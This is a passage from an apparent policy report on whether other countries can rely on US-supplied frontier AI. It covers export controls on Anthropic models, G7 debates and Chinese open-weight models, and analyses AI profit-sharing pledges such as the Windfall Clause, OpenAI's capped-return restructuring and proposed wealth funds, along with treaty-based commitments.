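On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The chosen partners were all American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

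The organisations that run America's critical infrastructure regained a powerful defensive tool before anyone abroad did, much as governments had put their own citizens first for vaccines, though the delay this time was short.

The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to powerful new models, as well as computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Glasswing then resumed its expansion, which Anthropic had said would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

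In his final letter, Lutnick reserves the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route. He also said that such letters, unlike reviews of licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments.

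OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request. A foreign customer may therefore receive a new model late, without any order that a newspaper could report or a court could examine.

Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm. If Anthropic can tell nationalities apart, the next order could be narrower. It might bar only users from China and Russia, so that users from France and Kenya would keep their access. It could also bar all foreigners but no Americans, in which case far fewer Americans would complain.

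### Becoming a trusted partner

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in advanced models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the meeting that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the first, so that the alternative to an American model would not be a Chinese one.

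India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all countries are. In his speech, as published on his official website, PMINDIA, he said that access should be "broad and inclusive" and that democracies should have such models to protect their essential systems. He also asked that the benefits of AI reach every country in the Global South, which includes many non-democracies.

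The G7 leaders discussed a narrower scheme, which diplomats said would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" that could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the summit's joint statement promised closer coordination on AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects. The leaders had not settled the access scheme. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the French president announced that democracies would work on a platform for common standards, with a ministers' meeting in September.

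A place on a list of trusted partners would have helped the EU in June. But if Washington alone decides who is on the list, it can also remove a country, so being listed does not make a country's access more secure. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be part of the process, so that they apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". That would be an improvement, because a partner involved in the decision would at least hear about a cut-off in advance, but small countries have little to offer in return for such a role.

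### Chip rules that changed three times

American policy on chip exports has also changed sharply within months. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. It let 18 close allies buy chips with few limits and set national caps for most other countries, including India, Malaysia and some NATO members, such as Poland. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

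Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government formally removed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026. The regulation that removed it also created the new licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries. Someone who began planning a data centre in Malaysia in January 2025 would have faced a cap, then no cap, then a licence requirement within 22 months. The removal of the cap was welcome, but a planner who had relied on it would be no better off now.

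The November regulation also affects chips that buyers already have. A data centre now needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS (2026), the American export bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. A data centre owner in Johor that wants to buy more chips must therefore accept American limits on who can use the ones it already owns.

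The same regulation deleted the export category for model weights. This helps anyone who hopes to license an American model and run it in their own country, but it may not protect them much. The government relied on other powers for the June letter, and it can send such a letter to one company in private.

### Selling the whole package

The United States has been trying to persuade other countries to depend on its AI. Under President Trump's 2025 order, the packages in its export programme combine chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications. This helps countries with few engineers because the parts already work together, but it also puts every part under the same export authorities. A buyer that took its chips from one country and its model from another would have more work to do at the start, but would keep more of its system if one of them cut it off.

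Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, thinks the June order badly damaged the programme. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls that only four months earlier, at a summit in India, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Experts told Axios that ad hoc decisions about model access were undermining the export effort (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

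Washington may also be discouraging countries from keeping an alternative to American AI. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported in August, to the 35 governments that signed an American statement on AI. The draft says that joining Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The likely target is a Chinese-led AI organisation that began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, it would be asking countries to give up an alternative supplier without guaranteeing their access to American AI.

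### China's offers by the same test

The amount a country keeps after a cut-off depends on the form of access, whichever country the AI comes from.

| Form | American example | Chinese example | What the country keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote service | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's app | Past answers and its own data |
| Service hosted at home | US-operated data centres in Qatar | Huawei's cloud centre in Egypt | Its own data, perhaps the machines |
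| Imported chips | Nvidia | Huawei | Working chips that age |
| Open weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Alibaba's Qwen | The model, but no right to a successor |

China looks better mainly because its companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei promotes DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Once these countries have downloaded a model, they do not need to trust any promise from Beijing about it. They may still worry about hidden flaws or political bias in the model, but their own engineers can at least investigate these.

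Countries that use open Chinese models need to consider whether the next model will be open too. Chinese developers have been behind the American leaders, and giving models away is a good way for a follower to win users and push down the leader's prices. A developer that took the lead would have more to gain by charging. In 2025, Alibaba did not release the weights of its large Qwen3-Max model. The Chinese government could also stop a release on security grounds, since the argument Lutnick made about Mythos would also apply to a Chinese model with the same abilities.

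China's mineral export controls show how it can use a supply that others depend on. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to all foreign buyers, not just American ones. By early June, European makers of car parts had shut some production lines because they could not get magnets. China then approved more licences. In October it announced much broader controls, and a few weeks later it suspended them for a year after a deal with President Trump.

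This quite closely resembles Anthropic's 18 days. In both cases, a government aimed a restriction at its rival, cut off third countries as well, and then restored supplies at its own discretion. The car-parts makers could at least draw on a stock of magnets for a few weeks. A third country choosing between Washington and Beijing therefore has little reason to think either would spare it. It has better reason to prefer whichever supplier hands over the model weights, and to buy from both if they allow it.

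### How far foreign publics trust either country

Opinion surveys suggest that people abroad trust neither the US nor the Chinese government very much. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, including about 28,000 people outside the United States, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% across countries trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Pew did not ask whether people expected either country to keep supplying AI, and it finished its interviews more than a year before the June order.

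Surveys of general reputation can rank China above the United States. The Democracy Perception Index, which the Alliance of Democracies published in May 2025, surveyed more than 110,000 people in 100 countries. The net score, the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative view, was +14% for China and −5% for the United States, down from +22% for the United States a year earlier. The index covered many more poor countries than Pew's survey did, so part of the difference between their results comes from who answered. The speed of the American decline is more relevant than the ranking to a promise that has to last ten years.

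Public opinion affects a minister's choice because voters may punish a government that relied on a distrusted supplier and then lost access. Governments also make their own judgements. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises an expert workshop held five days after the order. The participants concluded that the United States is often not seen as a credible long-term partner, and that other countries had reacted mainly to the American "kill switch" and much less to the dangers of the model itself. They thought that countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, could bargain for assured access. But they warned that such leverage may work only once, because a provider that has been pressured this way will look for other sources.

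### Would anyone cut off paying customers?

Providers want to sell, and a supplier that cuts off its customers will lose them. Macron made this argument at the G7, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, went further in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, writing that a lasting ban on foreign users would make frontier models unprofitable to develop. The June order fits this argument in some respects. It was the first use of the power, it covered only two of many models, and the government lifted it in less than three weeks.

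The government decides whether to cut off access, but the company loses the sales. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so when a cut-off costs an American company $100 in profit, the direct loss to the Treasury is about $21. The government also cares about jobs, share prices and its export programme, but it can weigh all of these against a security threat. In the incentive constraint, much of F, the value of future dealings, therefore goes to the company rather than to the government making the decision.

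Companies have tried to reassure customers about this risk. In 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. The promise has some value, because a court might overturn an order as legally doubtful as the one in June. But a company would normally have to obey the order during the case, and Anthropic chose to settle even though it had a motive to fight the order and a decent legal argument.

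It is also uncertain how many sales a provider loses by cutting off access. French and German ministers called for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris that opened five days after the order (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). The luxury group LVMH announced there that it would move its cloud services to the French company Scaleway, and a major hospital and an insurer also switched to European suppliers, according to The Innovator. But large organisations do not choose a new cloud provider in five days, so most of these decisions probably came from older worries. Governments were also already paying for sovereign AI projects, of which Kerry counts about 135 in 46 countries.

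The EU's behaviour suggests that the damage was modest. It joined Pax Silica in late June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. The aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance also suggests this. Kerry remembers them as a catastrophe for American technology companies, and the distrust did last, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Yet European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. Customers kept buying American services despite their anger because those services were better or cheaper.

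Open models could make the threat of lost sales stronger than it was in 2013. Customers then could not download a free substitute for Amazon's data centres, but today they can download a model that is some months behind the best and rent chips to run it. Suppliers who become unreliable will lose sales if that gap stays small, but customers will tolerate a good deal of unreliability if the leading companies pull far ahead.

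The argument from sales is weakest for a single small country, because a provider loses very little by cutting off one customer, whereas a worldwide ban annoys everyone at once. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Neither American nor Indian law required this. Nayara sued in Delhi and had its services back within about a week. Microsoft's large business and thousands of employees in India probably helped Nayara, and a refiner in a country where Microsoft had neither would have had less leverage.

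Self-interest protects ordinary AI services better than it protects access to the newest model. Anthropic's older models, for example, stayed available throughout June. A country that closes its own AI programme in exchange for access should keep enough engineers and chips to run a downloaded model, and should test switching to that model before it has to.

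## Company pledges to share AI profits

AI companies and their founders have promised to give away profits. A provider has a reason to keep supplying foreign customers because they pay for its services, but the recipients of donated profits would pay nothing, so a company needs some other reason to keep its promise. Lawyers have tried to design a promise that a company could not escape after it became extremely rich.

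### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report that OpenAI helped to fund, gives the most detailed design for a profit-sharing pledge. An AI company would sign a contract, long before it earned large profits, to donate part of its profits in any year when they became enormous relative to the world economy. No leading AI developer has signed such a contract.

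The size of the payment depends on the company's annual pre-tax profit, including that of its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. A body such as the World Bank would supply the gross world product figure. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of about 1% of gross world product as the start of a windfall. Measuring profit as a share keeps this threshold meaningful if AI makes the whole economy grow, since a profit that looks extraordinary today might then be fairly common.

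The payment rates rise in brackets, like income tax rates. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company that earns more always keeps more. The report's rates are illustrative, not a final proposal.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

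A company whose profits equal 2% of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, which comes to 0.009% of world output, and 20% of its profits above that, which comes to 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of the company's profits. If world output is $120 trillion, roughly its present level, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $251 billion, more than rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2025.

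Almost all of that money comes from the third bracket. A company with profits equal to 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion, would owe only $10.8 billion. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco made enough profit to owe anything. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since passed the lowest threshold, with about $132 billion of profit after tax in 2025, but it would owe only a few hundred million dollars.

The schedule therefore produces large sums only if one company captures a huge share of the gains. If ten companies each earned 0.9% of world output, they would owe $96 billion between them. A single company with the same total profit would owe about $1.9 trillion. A third country that expects several AI companies to prosper should ask for lower thresholds or a schedule based on the whole industry's profits.

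The company would pay the money to an independent body, for which O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three options. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to make grants where they expected the money to do the most good, perhaps with a limit on how much any one country could receive. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

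How much a country received would depend heavily on whether the money was divided equally or granted by experts. If a Windfall Trust divided the $251 billion equally, each person in the world would get about $30 a year, and Kenyans together would get about $1.7 billion. Experts might grant Kenya several times as much, or decide that the money would do more good elsewhere.

#### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

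A company might sign a pledge to attract staff and customers, or to make governments less inclined to tax or seize its business. The pledge costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In the report's example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost today is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

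The same formula gives a much higher expected cost once success is close. For a company with an even chance of earning those profits starting in five years, it is about $1.4 trillion. A board is unlikely to sign at that price, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive. The companies that sign will probably be those that think a windfall is remote, and the promise would become more expensive each year for a company that signed early.

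### Getting out of the clause

Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, objected in 2020 that the clause would give its signatory an enormous incentive to find a loophole. He argued that a company that earned $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. The clause's drafters have to work before any windfall exists, on a far smaller budget. Even if they spent $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much to get out of it.

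Leike made up these numbers to show the scale of the problem, and his upper figure is too high for the schedule above. A company earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. This lowers the ratio to 1:200,000, which is still far more lopsided than anything a court has dealt with. Leike's example of a lopsided case was the libel suit that McDonald's brought in 1990 against two British campaigners. They spent about £30,000 and the company reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio less extreme than 1:1,000. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

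However, legal spending has diminishing returns. After a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will do little to change a judge's mind. A recipient body with $100 million might therefore argue its case almost as well as a company with $1 trillion. This seems right in the courtroom, but a company can also use its money outside it, to lobby for a change in the law or to spend years rearranging its business so that the clause no longer applies.

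O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company earning a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest that the contract could require the company to pay the recipient body's legal fees and give that body access to any AI that would be an advantage in litigation. These terms would help if the company broke only its promise to share profits, but a company determined to avoid paying $251 billion would presumably also withhold the AI.

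The proposal's answers to simpler ways of avoiding payment are more convincing. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, but the clause can cover the whole corporate group. It might try to pay the money to shareholders first, but American law does not let a company pay dividends out of money it owes to someone else. It might sell its AI business to a company that had not signed, but the proceeds would count as profit under the clause.

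That last answer depends on the buyer paying full value. Suppose the majority shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while everyone else values it at $50 billion. The company sells the division to an outside firm that has not signed the clause, takes payment in that firm's shares, and distributes them to its own shareholders. A gain of $50 billion is below the lowest threshold, so if the company has little other profit, it owes nothing. If the windfall comes, the outside firm receives it, and the original shareholders still own part of that firm.

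### Why breaking the contract may pay

The recipient body could sue over such a sale, but English law would give it weak remedies. Other common-law countries, including the United States, have broadly similar rules on damages, so choosing a different court would not necessarily solve the problem.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, which are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its word. When that position depends on events that never happened, the judge estimates their likelihood but disregards any chance that is only "remote speculation". A judge might well treat a claim that one division will soon earn over 1% of world output as remote speculation. The company would hold most of the technical evidence and would have a strong incentive to argue for that conclusion.

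This difficulty mainly arises when a company breaches its pledge before the windfall. Once the profits appear in the company's accounts and a payment is overdue, the recipient body is claiming a known sum. A company that wanted to avoid paying would therefore have reason to rearrange its affairs before the profits arrive.

A court can also order a company to carry out the contract, a remedy called specific performance. English courts do not order this for a promise that is purely a gift, or where damages would be adequate, as they usually are for a promise to pay money. They also will not force a company to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, so an honest buyer of the technology could keep it.

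Even a company that already owes the money may do better by refusing to pay. Suppose it owes $251 billion, a legal fight would cost $5 billion, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would make it pay in full. Refusing would then cost it about $156 billion on average.

Contract damages compensate the injured party without punishing the other side, so in the incentive constraint, D ≤ qP + F, the penalty P is about the same size as the payment D. The parties cannot agree on a much larger P, because English courts strike out a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. Unless the company is almost certain to lose in court, qP is therefore smaller than D, and F, the value of the company's future dealings, has to make up the difference. In this example, a contract still reduces what the company would gain by defaulting from $251 billion to about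 $95 billion. Its reputation with customers, staff and governments would have to be worth at least that much to give it enough reason to pay.

American law looks somewhat more favourable to enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would be binding in the United States because courts there favour promises to charities, although California and New York still require the charity or someone else to have acted on the promise. Shareholders who objected to the donations would generally have three years from the signing to sue, so they could not wait for the windfall before suing. These points make it harder for a company to claim that it never owed the money, but they don't make defaulting cost more than paying.

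#### Repairs and their weaknesses

Several changes to the contract would help. For example, the recipient body could promise something in return, such as running and publicising charitable programmes, so that the clause would no longer be purely a gift. This would be easy, and there is little reason not to do it.

The two sides could also send disputes about the chance of a windfall to a panel of experts, who might take the possibility more seriously than a judge would. But the company would help choose the panel and would want AI sceptics on it. It would also know more about its technology than the panel did, and could break the contract when it saw that the panel's estimates were too low.

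Another fix is for both parties to agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, which would stop the company from arguing otherwise in court. A judge might treat this as a disguised penalty, since it could make the company liable for billions under a contract that would probably never have required it to pay anything. The contract could also name specific performance as the main remedy. English judges insist on deciding the remedy themselves and would probably not consider themselves bound by this clause, but it might still discourage a nervous company from defaulting.

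The most promising way to make these pledges easier to enforce is to commit shares instead of cash. English courts more readily order a company to hand over something unique, and a special class of shares would qualify because the recipient body could not buy it elsewhere. But if the company promises to issue the shares only after a windfall, it can still sell its technology first and leave the recipient with a stake in an empty company.

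A recipient that already owns shares in the company is much better protected. In the earlier example, the recipient would get its portion when the company passed the outside firm's shares to its own shareholders, so the majority could no longer enrich itself without enriching the recipient too. But the company has to give up shares at the start, when a windfall is still uncertain, and this removes much of what made the clause attractive to sign.

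### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI has tried both approaches, first promising its nonprofit parent any profits above a limit and later giving it shares instead. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

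The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and it came under pressure long before that. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have increased it sixfold in a decade. The company then needed tens of billions of dollars for computing power, and new investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut its planned investment by billions if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors.

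OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, writes that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds shares worth about $130 billion. The stake was about 26% of the company, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Taylor presents the new structure as simpler and says it gives the nonprofit major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives.

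#### What the nonprofit gave up

To see what the Foundation gained and lost, suppose the caps of all investors and staff added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure, and that under the old rules they would have collected this before the nonprofit received anything. This simplified example leaves out any additional shares.

| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
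| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if it earns a windfall. With these numbers, the old and new arrangements are worth the same to the Foundation at about $1.35 trillion.

Critics of the restructuring, including former OpenAI employees and law professors who wrote to state officials in 2025, objected that most of the profits above the cap, previously reserved for a charity with a duty to humanity, would now go to private shareholders. They also feared that the nonprofit would lose control of the company, as OpenAI had initially planned. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities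 there.

The critics are right that the Foundation gave up most of its claim in the future that the cap was written for. But it might never have collected the $9 trillion. Investors persuaded OpenAI to abandon the promise within seven years, while the company was still losing money and they stood to gain only a chance of future wealth. They would have had far more reason to attack it with trillions of dollars at stake. The quarter of the company that the Foundation already owns may be worth more than a claim to nearly everything, because that claim could have been cancelled later.

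The Foundation's shares do not determine what people in other countries will receive. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI, but gave no timetable and reserved nothing for particular countries. New medicines could help people everywhere, but the Foundation could meet the whole commitment by funding only laboratories in California.

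Public officials had some influence on the outcome. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes 18 months of negotiation involving bankers, lawyers and both attorneys general, and Taylor acknowledges that the company made several changes after talking to the attorneys general. They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions that included continued nonprofit control. In March 2025, a federal judge had denied a request by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, to block the change before trial. A year after the restructuring, Cameron (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that OpenAI was approaching a public sale of its shares. No foreign government had a formal role in the decision to remove the cap, although the mission concerned all of humanity.

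### A wealth fund for American citizens

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes another way to share the gains, a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns "directly to citizens" (quoted in Futurism). The paper leaves open how to finance the fund, and describes this and its other proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". It accepts that solutions will eventually have to be global, but its proposals are mostly about the United States.

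American politicians took up the idea quickly. In June President Trump spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026), though no legal mechanism existed for doing so. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that month to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a national fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and spend money on housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

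By early July OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. In October Cameron still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

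The payments would go to Americans, and that would probably be hard to change. A fund holding OpenAI's $42.6 billion and paying out 4% a year would give each American about $5 a year. The Sanders plan would create a fund of about $7 trillion, which would pay each American more than $800 a year at the same rate. Sharing that money equally with the rest of the world would cut the payment to about $34. An American politician who proposed this would be asking each voter to give up nearly $800 a year for people who cannot vote in American elections.

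The companies also have more to gain from sharing at home. The US government can tax them, delay their models or take their shares, while Kenya's government has much less influence over them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt. Both motives help to explain why the recipients would be in the United States, though neither would make the gift worthless to them.

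Companies have used this kind of insurance before. O'Keefe and colleagues recount how Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. In China, Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan for social causes in 2021, as the government tightened its control of technology companies and called for "common prosperity". That money was also mainly for use at home.

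An American wealth fund might still help foreign customers a little. When cutting them off reduces an American AI company's profit, the Treasury already bears about a fifth of the loss through lower corporate tax revenue. If a public fund also owned 5% of the company, the public's share of the loss would rise to about 25%, and if it owned half, to about 60%. Washington would have a stronger financial reason to keep allowing exports. It would also have a new reason to oppose donating profits abroad, since each dollar donated would reduce the value of its citizens' shares.

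### The Anthropic founders' pledge

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match those donations.

The founders' statement does not appear to be legally binding. It named no charity that could claim the money and set no deadline for giving it. American courts enforce some promises to charities, but to sue, a charity would first have to show that the founders had promised it something. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away more than half of their wealth, is not legally binding, but the Founders Pledge commits technology entrepreneurs by contract to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

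A founder who broke such a public promise would be embarrassed, which may be enough to make those who were sincere keep it. Anthropic's co-founders are also few and easy to identify, so none of them can hide a failure to give behind a collective total, as governments did with climate finance. But the pledge covers their personal wealth, not the company's profits. If the founders together owned a tenth of Anthropic, the pledge would apply to 8% of the company. They could also fulfill it without giving anything to other countries.

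Pledges become much firmer once the donor transfers the shares, because an employee who has irrevocably given stock to a charity cannot take it back, even if they change their mind. When Google went public in 2004, it promised to devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. The promise was small and came due almost immediately, so Google had little reason or time to reconsider.

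### Could a third country sue?

No foreign country appears to have a right to sue under any of the existing pledges. The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity, and usually only state attorneys general can take a charity's managers to court for misusing its money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware answer to people in their own states, and a foreign government could not make them act. The Anthropic founders have made no contract with any country, and any rights created by the wealth fund proposals would belong to American citizens.

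A Windfall Clause could be different, because its drafters can decide who may enforce it. In the basic design, the recipient body signs the contract and can sue the company for an unpaid donation. A country waiting for a grant from that body would normally have no claim of its own. But the contract could expressly allow specified countries to enforce it, which English law permits even if they have not signed it. A group of countries could ask for this right together and share the cost of a case that none of them could afford alone.

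Those countries would also need some control over the body that receives the money, which could waste it or agree to a poor settlement. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a proposal from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which a charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and sue them. With a Windfall Trust, ordinary beneficiaries might be able to exercise these rights, wherever they lived. The rights would protect money that had reached the charity, but they would not force a company to send it.

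Even a country with a clear right to sue the company would have no contract with the company's government. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a private agreement cannot override taxation. If an American company earned $2.4 trillion, Congress could tax most of it before the company made any donation, and voters who wanted the money spent at home might support the tax.

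## Binding a government by treaty, contract and reputation

A company can keep its pledge and still lose the money to its own government, so a third country would want a promise from that government too. The ordinary ways for a government to bind itself are to sign a treaty, accept a foreign court's authority, let investors lend against a pledge, or stake its reputation in public. In the incentive constraint, D ≤ qP + F, each of these should raise the penalty (P), the chance of suffering it (q) or the value of future dealings (F). The payment may fall due after two American elections and after the leader has become far more powerful, so the minister also needs to know whether breaking the promise would still bring those added penalties and losses by then.

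### Hard to join, easy to leave

An American president can make an international promise in any of several legal forms, which *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) describes for Congress. Most American international commitments are not treaties in the constitutional sense.

| Form | Who has to agree | How a later government can end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binding statement | The president | By ignoring it |
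| Agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The president gives notice |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Congress passes another statute |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president gives notice |

President Obama treated the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement and did not ask the Senate to approve it. As the Congressional Research Service (2017) pointed out, a later president could therefore probably withdraw unilaterally. President Trump has now done so twice. He announced the first exit in June 2017, but members could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year before leaving. According to 21st Century Chronicle, the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and the United States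 rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021. The three-year restriction had expired by the time Trump began the second exit in January 2025, so it took only a year.

The lock did delay withdrawal, and a treaty on AI benefits could have a longer one. But the United States stopped contributing to the Green Climate Fund in 2017 while it was still a party, so membership didn't make it pay. A president who leaves on proper notice also breaks no rule, so P is zero. If the leader can leave at a year's notice, a ten-year promise is legally binding only for the next year.

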